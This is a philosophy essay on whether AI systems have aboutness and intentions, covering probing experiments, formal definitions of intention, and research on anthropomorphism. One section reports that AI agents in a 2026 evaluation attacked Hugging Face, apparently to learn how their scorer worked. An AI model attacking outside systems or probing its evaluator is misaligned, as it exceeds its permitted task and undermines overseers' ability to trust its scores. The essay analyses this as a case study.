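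Suppose there are only two activations, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the best formula is *h*₁ − *h*₂, where a positive result means firm A and a negative one means firm B. A scan with activations of 3 and 1 gives 2, so the probe correctly answers "A". But if the rest of the classifier calculates *p* only from *h*₁ + *h*₂, the probe can easily identify the maker even though the maker makes no difference to *p*.

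An *intervention* can reveal this. We swap the activations from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3, which changes the probe's answer to "B", and let the classifier finish its calculation. The sum is still 4, so *p* stays the same, and we can conclude that the classifier wasn't using what the probe found. If the classifier had used *h*₁ alone, *p* could have changed.

Most theories of content require that a system use the information it carries, as animals use edge detectors in the brain to find food. Only the intervention tests whether a network uses the information. The test is imperfect because an artificial change can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, and we may learn little from its behaviour there. Researchers can guard against this by making random changes of the same size and comparing the effects.

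An early and influential example is Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change sides. As Coelho Mollo and Millière report, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the network only to predict moves from transcripts of games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its activations nevertheless encoded the state of the board.

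Nanda and colleagues (2023) found directions in the activations corresponding to "mine", "yours" and "empty" for each square, from the point of view of the player about to move. When they edited the activations to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. For example, suppose three neighbouring squares in a line are empty, yours and mine, in that order. A move to the empty square is legal because it traps your disc. If the middle disc becomes mine, there is nothing left to trap in that line, and the move should become less probable. The transcript stays the same, so the change in the predictions must come from the edited activations.

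This is good evidence that the network used something like a record of the board. Whether the record is about the world is less certain. The moves in a transcript completely determine the position, so the network could be described as tracking a complicated property of its input. A scan doesn't determine whether a patient has a tumour, since two patients can have identical scans when only one has a tumour. Othello-GPT shows that training can produce a useful internal record that nobody asked for, but it is weaker evidence that such a record is about anything outside the data.

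Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that Othello is an unusually tidy case, with fixed pieces and strict rules, and expect pre-training on ordinary text to produce such content only in limited domains. They also report growing evidence that language models represent the people and things mentioned in a text, and that these representations affect what the models write. They cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave language models a few colour words paired with numerical colour codes and tested whether the models could continue the pattern. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this task involves more than language, because the right answer depends on what the colours are like. However, text on the internet contains many colour codes, so a model might get the answer right from the text alone.

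### Answering for what one says

None of these experiments would satisfy Tortoreto, who thinks that original intentionality requires a certain standing among other speakers. A doctor who says that a shadow is a tumour has made a commitment. Her colleagues can ask for her reasons, and she is responsible for the mistake if she is wrong. Philosophers call having this standing being in the "space of reasons". Tortoreto thinks that language models are outside it and that the meanings they use depend on people. He interprets training on human feedback as adjusting models to people's norms.

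Tortoreto compares a model's states with people's implicit beliefs, which are also learned statistically and hard to inspect. He thinks the difference is that a person is answerable for her beliefs and the model isn't, whereas Searle attributes it to consciousness or biology. Tortoreto allows that a system with a different architecture could in principle become answerable.

Chatbots often give reasons when a user asks, and withdraw a claim when the user objects. But the same model may simultaneously be defending the opposite claim to another user, and it's hard to say which claim it is committed to. Tortoreto seems right that something is missing here.

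The question is whether what's missing is aboutness. A dog that hears its owner open a tin expects food, and a baby who watches her father hide a toy under a blanket may look for it there. Nobody asks either of them for reasons, yet the dog's expectation seems to be about food whether or not anyone interprets it that way, and it is wrong if the tin contains paint. Even Searle, who argued that running a program isn't enough for intentionality, attributed intentionality to animals as well as people.

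A defender of the argument could say that the baby will one day be answerable for what she says. But her search is about the toy now, and the dog will never be answerable. The defender could also weaken the requirement and ask only that a creature notice its mistakes and adjust. The dog does this when it sniffs the paint and walks away. But a program that tests its own code, finds a fault and corrects it may do this too. If so, the argument no longer separates living things from machines.

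Answerability is better treated as a condition for *asserting* something. Dogs and babies don't assert anything, so they are no longer counterexamples. Coelho Mollo and Millière can also accept the condition, because they never claimed that language models make assertions. A chatbot's sentence could then be about a tumour, and be false, even though the chatbot hasn't asserted a falsehood as a doctor can.

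## Whether an AI system can intend an outcome

A weather forecast can be about tomorrow's rain without being a commitment to make it rain. Similarly, the scan classifier could represent tumours without intending to find any. The question is more open for AI *agents*, systems that pursue a task through many steps and often try something else when a step fails. Whether they have intentions depends on what an intention is.

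### Reasons and plans

*Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The answer has to give the person's reason for acting. If someone knocks over a cup and says "I was startled", he has mentioned a cause but not a reason. If he says "I didn't know I was doing that", the question doesn't apply.

Her main example is a man who pumps poisoned water into a house. We can ask why he is moving his arm up and down, then ask why again after each answer. He is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the house's tank, and filling the tank to poison the people inside. Each answer describes the same action in terms of a more distant aim. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that this order reverses the agent's own reasoning, which runs from end to means. The poisoner would have started with the aim of killing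 the people inside and worked back to moving the pump handle.

Suppose the man knows about the poison but doesn't care, and is only doing the job he is paid to do. Anscombe thinks he doesn't poison the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) says he does so intentionally, although he doesn't intend to. He may deserve blame either way, but on both views a person can knowingly cause something without intending it.

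*Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* gives a test that separates the two pumpers. An action has at least partly failed if an intended effect doesn't occur, but its success doesn't depend on whether a foreseen side effect occurs. If nobody falls ill, the poisoner has failed, but the hired man has done his job. People also intend the means they use to reach their goals. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes Bratman's example of two bombers who both know that their bombs will kill children. Terror Bomber attacks a school because the deaths will weaken the enemy, while Strategic Bomber attacks a plant. Only Terror Bomber intends the deaths, although he may take no pleasure in them.

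*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) starts from intentions for the future. People decide in advance what they will do, and these decisions help them coordinate their later actions, so intentions have to fit together in a way that desires don't. Bratman may want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper, knowing he can't do both. It would be irrational for him to intend both, because he would have a plan he knew he couldn't carry out.

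Calling an intention a commitment means that someone who has one tends to keep it without reconsidering, looks for ways to achieve it, and checks whether they are working. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses a definition from the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, "choice with commitment". Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, gives the example of a robot that reaches a door it can't open. If it intends to get to the other side, we expect it to look for another way in or to ask for help.

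### Guaranteeing an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention for AI systems in terms of acting for a reason. In its simplest form, the definition says that an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intended them to grow.

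Suppose a robot can fetch a parcel worth 10 by a route that is worth -3 and sets off a bell. Staying put is worth 0.

| | Value of going | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 |
| The parcel arrives whatever the robot does | 7 | 10 |
| The bell rings whatever the robot does | 7 | 0 |

The robot intended to get the parcel, because staying would be better than going if the parcel were guaranteed. Staying would still be worse if the bell were guaranteed to ring, so the robot didn't intend to ring it.

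The definition also covers means to an end. Suppose that 1 of the 3 units of cost is for pressing a button that opens a door on the way. If the robot set off without pressing it, it would find the door shut and end up with −2. If the door were certain to open anyway, setting off without pressing the button would be worth 10 − 2 = 8, which is more than the 7 it gets by pressing it. The robot therefore intended the door to open. But we get this answer only if we consider the alternative of setting off without pressing the button. If we considered only the alternative of staying at home, where an open door is worth nothing to the robot, we would wrongly conclude that it didn't intend the door to open.

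The full definition deals with *policies*, rules for what to do in each situation, and with *settings*, the ways in which matters of chance might turn out. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a certain setting if that outcome belongs to a set Y, and there is an alternative policy π̂, such that:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with the outcomes in Y fixed as π would have made them

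Ward and colleagues also require that no smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough. To see why they need a set, suppose the same trip also brings a letter worth 10, so that going is now worth 17. With only the parcel guaranteed, staying is worth 10, which is less than going. With both guaranteed, staying is worth 20, so the robot intended to get both. Adding the bell to the set would still give 20, so the rule about smaller sets excludes it. The restriction to settings excludes luck. On a day when a colleague would have brought the parcel whatever the robot did, the robot doesn't intentionally cause its arrival.

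This definition uses the agent's own utilities and its own model of cause and effect. Ward and colleagues borrow the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to murder him and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was.

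The definition excludes side effects, even when they are certain and terrible. Lawyers sometimes count these as *indirectly* intended, for example when someone destroys a plane for the insurance money and kills the passengers. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* discusses a harder problem: a harm that seems intended can turn out to be closely attached to a neutral effect, with only the neutral effect intended. Suppose the robot pushes a guard down some steps to clear a doorway. If our model has separate variables for the guard's position and his injury, the robot intended only that he be out of the way, but if a single variable covers both, it intended the injury. The mathematics doesn't determine which model to use.

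This definition also differs from Bratman's account. Bratman imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand. He gets a reward for hitting either target, but he knows that the machines will shut down if he is about to hit both. He sensibly tries for both and, through skill, hits the first target. He hits it intentionally, but Bratman denies that he *intends* to hit it. If he did, he would also intend to hit the other target, and he knows he can't hit both. On Ward and colleagues' definition, he does intentionally cause the hit, since a guaranteed hit would have made his efforts pointless.

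The definition covers whatever an agent acts to achieve, whether or not it is part of a plan. A robot that remembered nothing and worked out its best move again every second could satisfy it. Ward and colleagues say they capture commitment because the agent chooses a whole policy, which settles its later decisions. But their agent is committed only because it chooses just once in their model, whereas Bratman's planner has to stick to a decision that he could reconsider.

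### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Researchers can't easily find out what an AI system values or what causal links it represents, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. In this version, researchers fix an outcome and see whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller change would have had that effect, the system behaviourally intended the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for a system that maximises its expected utility however its surroundings change, and that switches policy only for a strictly better one.

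Few real systems come close to this, and without it the behavioural version is very permissive. A thermostat will leave the heating off if a fire already keeps the room at 20 degrees, so by this test it intends to warm the room when it turns the heating on. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems. They say that the better we can model a system as a rational agent, the more appropriate it is to attribute intentions to it.

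Ward and colleagues apply the test to programs that play CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. Researchers trained the programs by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a program's parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. One program trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers later placed a coin directly in front of it, the program carried on to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that the coin was not, by itself, a sufficient reason for its policy. Another program, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when a coin was directly in front of it, so on their definition it did intend to get the coin.

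We can't conclude that the program which ignored the coin intended to reach the end of the level, because a habit of running to the right would have produced the same behaviour. To show that it had more than a habit, we would have to guarantee that it reached the end and see whether it stopped running.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to get emergency help and not to treat himself. When the researchers added to his message that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make him seek help. They also instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple, and stopped if the user mentioned a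 banana.

The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than tell GPT-4 that the user already had this knowledge. The same could be true of the ambulance example, because mentioning an ambulance may simply make advice about aspirin more probable.

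### Scoring "functional intentionality"

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a Functional Intentionality Test, or FIT. By "intentionality" they mean a pattern of behaviour from which courts and philosophers infer an intention. Aboutness doesn't come into it. Evaluators would give a system a score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- *purpose*: whether its behaviour keeps to a stable objective
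- *foresight*: whether it anticipates consequences
- *volition*: whether it starts things without a prompt
- *temporal commitment*: whether it persists over time and through interruptions
- *coherence*: whether its means fit its ends

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to assess AI agents, describes a scale for purpose. At the lower end, a system scores 0 if it only reacts, 1 if it can restate a goal but is easy to divert from it, and 2 if it keeps to the goal within a single context.

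The overall score is the average of the five scores. A system with an overall score below 1.0 is at level 0. Level 1 starts at 1.0, level 2 at 2.0, level 3 at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari want human supervision to increase with the level.

The paper reports no results for real systems. Its one example is a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer. The paper estimates the assistant's score at about 3.0, or level 3, and suggests that the lawyer should have to approve important clauses. It presents the test as a measurement proposal and leaves it to later work to check whether human raters would agree with one another. Even agreement wouldn't prove much by itself, since people readily see intentions where there are none.

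Averaging also hides differences that matter. Suppose one system scores 3 on every dimension, and another scores 4 on foresight, purpose and temporal commitment, 3 on coherence and 0 on volition. Both average 3.0, although the second never starts anything on its own. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend different safeguards for different dimensions, so the five scores would be more useful to a regulator than the level.

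Chiappetta and Mahari claim only that a high score would show goal-like behaviour, and they say they aren't attributing consciousness or moral agency to AI systems. They also warn that a system might simulate this behaviour during a test but not show it in use. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents its "intention quotient" more plainly as a measure of evidence. It rates how strongly a program's behaviour suggests that the program is planning towards a particular state of the world, and a value close to 1 means strong evidence.

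### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation, the AI agents being tested attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers.

If METR is right, the agents would have had little reason to attack had they been certain to learn about the scorer anyway. On Ward and colleagues' definition, they intended to gain that knowledge and to carry out whatever parts of the attack were means to it. Any harm to Hugging Face that didn't help them would be a side effect. Investigators could test this by giving similar agents the knowledge in advance, in a safe simulation, and seeing whether they still attacked. METR's records left out a small fraction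 of the activity, and its investigators had to rely on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable for much of the analysis. Whether so many agents could hold an intention jointly is a separate question.

### Whose goal is it?

Some people object that an AI system has no goals of its own, because its objective belongs to whoever trained or instructed it. For example, GPT-4 tried to elicit the word "banana" only because researchers told it to.

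But a system may not pursue what its trainers wanted. The CoinRun trainers wanted a program that collected coins, but one of their programs ran past the coins. The attack on Hugging Face was outside the tasks OpenAI had given its agents. We can't explain either case by saying the system was carrying out its trainers' intentions.

Even when the goals match, the source of a goal doesn't settle whose goal it is. An apprentice mends a boiler because her employer told her to, and she still intends to mend it. The objector can reply that the apprentice made the goal her own. She took the job for reasons, she has to fit the repair in with her other plans, and she could quit. This objection is better because it depends on what the agent can do with a goal, not on who supplied it. The parcel robot can weigh delivering the parcel only against the time and energy the trip takes.

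AI agents built on language models are harder to classify. They can reject one step because it would interfere with another, which is part of what Bratman requires for intention. However, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that AI models have no single identity and that prompts can make them play many different roles. This is a good reason not to attribute an intention to the model itself, but a weaker reason to deny one to a single run that keeps to the same goal for days and works around obstacles.

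### Understanding and experience

Another natural objection is that nobody can intend an outcome without understanding it. Ward and colleagues partly agree, since their main definition requires the agent to represent how its action leads to the outcome. The parcel robot would need to represent that pressing the button opens the door, but wouldn't need to know what parcels are for.

Behaviour can provide some evidence of this much understanding. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Richens and Everitt that a system which acts nearly optimally under a wide range of changes must encode an approximate causal model of its surroundings. A fixed rule is enough to explain how a thermostat copes with one kind of change, but it becomes a less plausible explanation as a system copes with more kinds.

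Anscombe's account requires the agent to know what it is doing and why. Bridewell suggests that for software we might require only that it can report which intentions it is carrying out. Language models produce such reports easily. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning, it wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first. But Anscombe asked whether even people can determine their intentions just by saying what they are. A model's report could be plausible text that has little to do with what produced its behaviour. The best check is to guarantee the outcome the model reports intending and see whether its behaviour changes. Once the user had said "monkey", GPT-4 moved on to "banana", as it should have if its report was accurate.

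The demand for experience is harder to assess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the knowledge involved in acting for a reason needn't be a conscious belief. A woman can drive home intentionally while thinking about something else. But she is conscious and could turn her attention to the road, so her case doesn't show that something with no experience could intend to get home. A defender of the objection might add that intending involves wanting, and that a thing that feels nothing can't want anything. That depends on whether wanting is more than a tendency to pursue something, and many philosophers of action use the word to mean only such a tendency.

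Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks purposeful activity, such as a spider's, below intentional action, and intentional action below the autonomous acts of self-conscious people. AI agents don't clearly belong on the spider's level, even if placing them there seems cautious. Some can write out a plan and revise it when a step fails, which a spider can't do, but a spider may have experiences that they lack. Planning, self-knowledge and experience usually occur together in people, so we have rarely had to decide which of them an intention requires.

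## The objection that this is anthropomorphism

METR's investigators wrote that the attack on Hugging Face seemed "motivated" by something, a word we normally use for people and animals. Critics would call this anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that lacks them. They may mean that the statement is false, that it reflects our psychology rather than the machine, or that making it does harm. Each charge needs its own evidence, and one can be true even if the others are false.

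### Falsehood, projection and harm

The charge of falsehood runs as follows:

1. Only something with a mind has intentionality.
2. AI systems don't have minds.
3. Therefore it is false that any AI system has intentionality.

The first premise can't cover every sense of "intentionality", because nobody thinks a thing needs a mind to have a function, to steer someone's gaze, or to have the derived aboutness of a printed word. It is plausible only for original aboutness and intention, and even there, philosophers dispute the second premise. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories of belief and desire imply that language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act, can have both. It allows that one kind of theory may not imply this, because theories of that kind require inner workings like a human's. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in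 the age of Large Language Models*, review much of this debate and find no strong evidence that AI systems genuinely have intentionality. They add that even if a model's words are about things in the world, it doesn't follow that the model has mental states.

This disagreement is mostly about what a mind is, and calling a view anthropomorphic can't settle it. Anthropomorphism means attributing a human trait to something that lacks it, so a critic who uses the word has assumed what they need to show.

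The charge of projection is more modest:

1. People see intentions in anything that moves or talks in certain ways, whether or not it has any.
2. Chatbots talk in these ways.
3. So people would see intentions in chatbots even if there were none.
4. Therefore the fact that chatbots seem to have intentions is little or no evidence that they do.

Psychologists have good evidence for the first premise. Viewers of an animation by Heider and Simmel saw geometric shapes chase, fight and escape from one another. In the 1960s, users credited Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA with understanding, although it only matched patterns in what they typed.

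The charge of anthropomorphism doesn't show that chatbots lack intentions. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes our instinct to infer mental states in anything that can converse with us, and declares that in the case of language models "This assumption is wrong." But the instinct would produce the same belief whether the belief was true or false, and its errors in other cases don't show that it is wrong about language models.

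The charge of harm concerns what we ought to say:

1. People who attribute intentions to a machine trust it too much, or blame it instead of its makers.
2. This trust and blame leave people worse off.
3. Therefore we should avoid the attribution.

The objection's first premise is a claim about human behaviour, which experiments can test. But even proof of harm wouldn't make the attribution of intentionality false, and the same applies to Johnson's worry about disconnecting computers from their makers.

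### A dilemma for technological intentionality

Defenders of technological intentionality also face a dilemma. If "intentionality" keeps its human sense, in which a conscious subject takes something *as* something, artefacts don't have it. If we remove from its meaning whatever artefacts lack, they may have it, but then "function", "bias" or "influence" would work just as well and mislead fewer people. The dilemma is stronger against some of the four senses than against others.

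The objection is decisive against the *function* sense of technological intentionality. Johnson uses her triad to trace what a computer system does to the purposes of the people who made it, and we can say this without calling the system's part "intentionality". Gunkel thinks her theory treats human beings as too exceptional, but agreeing with him gives us no more reason to use the word.

The case for *directedness* is slightly better. "Influence" is too broad to replace it, since a mountain also influences climbers, but "selects and presents" describes quite precisely what an ultrasound scanner does. Verbeek once conceded that, strictly speaking, technological intentionality does not exist. His supporters could reply that "intentionality" marks effects that no designer intended, but we already have other words for those. For example, a classifier that responds to a scanner's grain has a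 bias, even if nobody wanted it to. Redaelli introduced "preter-intentionality" for a related kind of effect, partly because the older terms suggested intentions that he didn't want to attribute.

The dilemma fails against *aboutness*. Suppose the scan classifier gives a high *p* to an old scar. We can say that the classifier is biased towards scars and that it influenced the radiologist, but neither statement implies that its output was wrong. "Function" isn't enough either, because a jammed door fails to perform its function without misrepresenting anything. We can call the high *p* a mistake about this patient only if we take it to stand for a tumour. The idea of standing for something also applies beyond human beings, since a dog's expectation can be about food. This supports Cappelen and Dever's view that the human case needn't set the standard for aboutness.

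*Intention* is a mixed case. If intention requires experience, nobody has shown that an AI system has intentions. Ward and colleagues leave experience out of their definition, and a critic could call what remains "goal-directed behaviour". But their definition can still be used to distinguish what the agents were pursuing when they attacked Hugging Face from the damage they caused on the way, and the word "influence" can't. Applying the same definition to a thermostat adds nothing to a description of its switch.

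The word is therefore least useful in the senses that most clearly apply to machines.

Philosophers are free to redefine words, as physicists did with "work". In the physicist's sense, someone who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it, but nobody concludes that holding it took no effort. The redefinition is harmless because physicists state a formula and draw their conclusions from it alone. A redefinition causes confusion when people keep drawing conclusions from the old meaning. Freire and colleagues recall McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics" for names like UNDERSTAND, which can make a programmer feel that a piece of code understands. Ward and colleagues' redefinition of "intention" is like the physicists', because anyone can check what follows from it. Verbeek's use of "intentionality" is riskier because he relies on it to bring artefacts within ethics, although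 the word's connection with ethics came from its older meaning.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett's work suggests a way to resist the charge of falsehood without first showing that the machine has a mind. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Suppose a bishop is attacking a chess program's queen. From the *physical stance*, we would calculate the program's next move from the electrical state of the computer, which nobody could do in practice. From the *design stance*, we would ask how the programmers meant the program to work and assume it works that way. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the program as a rational player that knows where the pieces are and wants to win, so we expect it to save the queen.

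The intentional stance is quick and reliable here, even for someone who has never seen a line of code. Freire and colleagues don't think this makes it true that the program wants to save its queen. They regard the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about the nature of the program. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) concludes that if ascribing agency to AI systems is useful, and perhaps indispensable for explaining them, that should be at least good evidence that they really are agents. *Interpretationism* goes further, holding that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

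One worry is that language models are too inconsistent to pass, because a model may give different answers when someone rephrases the question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this on 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which the players have secret roles, and experiments in social science. For each case, a model answered 16 questions about a single unknown, such as whether the patient has the disease. Some questions asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision and described the stakes as a threshold, as how much worse one error would be than the other, or as a bet.

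They then asked whether one number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict all 16 answers. For some of the decisions they used the formula

logit Pr(yes) = α + β[logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the probability above which a rational agent would answer yes, and logit(*z*) is the logarithm of the odds, log(*z*/(1 − *z*)). Suppose α is 0, *z* is 0.6 and τ is one third. The odds are 1.5 for *z* and 0.5 for τ, a ratio of 3. If β is 1, the formula gives odds of 3 to 1 that the model answers yes, or 75%. If β is 3, the odds are 3³, or 27 to 1, which is about 96%. A model with a high β acts almost as if it had a fixed belief and a sharp threshold. If β is near 0, the model answers almost at random.

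To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from a model's answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These predictions stayed accurate for types of question, and even areas, that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. The inferred belief also changed as a model reasoned about a case, so it may sometimes belong to a particular run rather than to the model in general.

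This is a good answer to the worry about inconsistency, at least for questions with two possible answers. But it doesn't show that the models have beliefs in any richer sense, and Smolin and Wilder set aside whether interpretationism is correct. The scan classifier, for example, already computes a single number, *p*. If a programmer added 16 simple routines that turned *p* into a percentage, a bet, a recommendation and so on, the classifier would pass this test almost perfectly. An interpretationist could accept that it has a very limited belief about the scan, but anyone who finds that absurd will conclude that good prediction isn't enough to establish belief.

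Ned Block objects that behaviour alone can't show where intelligence lies. He imagines a machine that stores sensible replies, which people wrote in advance, for every conversation that could occur in an hour. We could predict its replies by treating it as an intelligent person, but the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote them. The machine would need too many replies to exist in practice, but the example shows that it matters how a system produces its behaviour.

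The case for treating useful prediction as evidence is stronger. If we can keep predicting what a system does from one assumption about its goal, in situations nobody prepared it for, something inside the system must explain that success. Stored replies become a less likely explanation as the situations become more varied. We still have to look inside the system to find the actual explanation.

### Why chatbots seem to have minds

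Those who say we project minds onto AI systems also have to explain why we see minds so easily. Freire and colleagues report Justin Barrett's suggestion that we inherited an overactive agent detector. Mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator did our ancestors little harm, but failing to notice a real predator could kill them. Language triggers this detector especially strongly, because until recently almost anything that could hold a varied conversation was a person.

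In *Noosemia*, De Santis and Rizzi (2025) think the experience of attributing intentionality and an inner life to a generative AI system is new enough to need its own name, which they form from the Greek words for "mind" and "sign". They attribute noosemia to a combination of the system's skill with language, the user's inability to see how it produces that language, and her surprise at the answer. They compare her to someone at a magic show who knows there is a trick and is enchanted anyway. One of their examples is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in a 2025 interview that he had given GPT-5 a question he didn't fully understand, and that the answer was so good he sat back in his chair with a "weird feeling".

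ELIZA's users had a similar experience, but De Santis and Rizzi think it depended less on how well the program performed, since ELIZA followed a narrow script. They also distinguish noosemia from animism, in which people treat objects or places as alive, because a chatbot can produce noosemia without a face or body. They call the withdrawal of such projections *a-noosemia*.

De Santis and Rizzi say that noosemia is something users do, and that it doesn't show that the machine has intentionality. They based the idea partly on their own experiences and didn't set out to test it. If surprise matters as much as they suggest, people who know chatbots well should attribute less intentionality to them. The evidence on this is mixed. Freire and colleagues cite research in which people who used language models more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to them. This could be because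 people who think a chatbot is conscious are keener to talk to it, but the result doesn't suggest that the effect wears off with use.

### Experiments on attribution

In an experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave higher ratings when that computer asked for them than when a computer in another room did, as though they wanted to be polite. This may have been a social reflex, since someone can be polite to a computer without believing it has feelings. Later studies found that people often explain a robot's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, and do so more when the robot looks human, makes gestures or seems to follow them with its eyes.

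More recent experiments separate what people are told about an AI system from what the system does. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, based three short videos on Dennett's stances. The first presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, the second presented them as tools for certain tasks, and the third as companions with intentions. In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

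People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, but it was small, and the type of capacity mattered far more. Across all groups, "cognitive" capacities such as remembering things averaged 4.60, while "emotional" ones averaged 1.75. The emotional set included having intentions, having free will and holding beliefs, and it averaged only 2.15 even in the companion group. So most of these people apparently didn't think that a language model has intentions in any strong sense, whatever they might say in conversation.

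Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people in August 2025, and the companion video had a similar effect. Among the ten capacities in both surveys, ratings of the cognitive ones fell from 5.58 to 5.22 in nine months, while ratings of the emotional ones hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. This explanation would fit De Santis and Rizzi's emphasis on surprise better than the research on consciousness does.

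Irony offers a less direct way to test whether people attribute intentions, because an ironic remark makes sense only if the speaker means something other than the literal meaning of the words. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, recorded the brain activity of 59 Mandarin speakers while they read short dialogues. In one, someone says, "I ate fried chicken all day today," and gets the reply, "You ate so healthily!" All the participants read the same replies, but the researchers told 29 of them that the replies came from an AI companion and the other 30 that they came from a person.

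Afterwards, participants said how they had understood each reply that didn't fit. With 40 such dialogues per person, the main results were roughly these:

| How participants took the reply | From an AI companion | From a person |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 634 (55%) | 842 (70%) |
| A misunderstanding | 455 (39%) | 177 (15%) |
| Politeness | 40 (3%) | 102 (9%) |

The brain recordings were consistent with this. Ironic replies produced a stronger signal than literal ones from about half a second after the crucial word. Rao and colleagues interpret this as the effort of rejecting the literal meaning. The difference in signal was 0.62 microvolts when the reply came from a person and 0.35 when it came from an AI. They conclude that people take a *partial* intentional stance towards AI companions.

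The study was small, and the researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance. They also treated the category "misunderstanding" as a sign that participants saw no intention behind the reply. But someone who says that an AI companion misunderstood a remark about fried chicken may still be crediting it with an attempt to understand. The options didn't distinguish that person from someone who meant that the program had simply produced the wrong words.

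People also don't always believe what they say. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that someone can say "ChatGPT is conscious" without believing it. The same is true of "ChatGPT wants me to rephrase this."

None of these results can show whether AI systems have intentions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the language models were the same whichever video people had watched. In the irony experiment, no AI took part in the dialogues. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states explicitly that it examines when people attribute a mind to AI and does not judge whether AI has one.

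The results support part of the charge of projection, because they show that our attributions depend on things other than the machine, but they don't show that the machine itself has no effect. Researchers could test whether it does by keeping the description the same and varying the system. They might compare an agent that finds another route when its first one fails with an agent that only produces equally fluent text about finding one. If people could tell the two apart, their impressions would have some value as evidence.

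A chatbot's testimony about itself doesn't help much either. *AI and World Models* quotes a chatbot that says it only processes language and recognises patterns, but the paper suggests that developers may have trained it to answer that way. If so, its denial is no better evidence than a claim to have feelings would be.

### Watson on rhetoric and harm

Watson (2019), in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the popular comparison between neural networks and brains hides three serious differences. Networks are *brittle*. Researchers got a good image classifier to label a panda as a gibbon by adding noise that people can't see. Networks are also *inefficient*, and may need millions of examples to learn what a child can learn from one. Finally, they are *myopic*, in that they can recognise the parts of an object but miss how the parts fit together.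 When someone moved Kim Kardashian's mouth and one of her eyes to the wrong places in a photograph, a network's confidence that the photograph showed a person increased.

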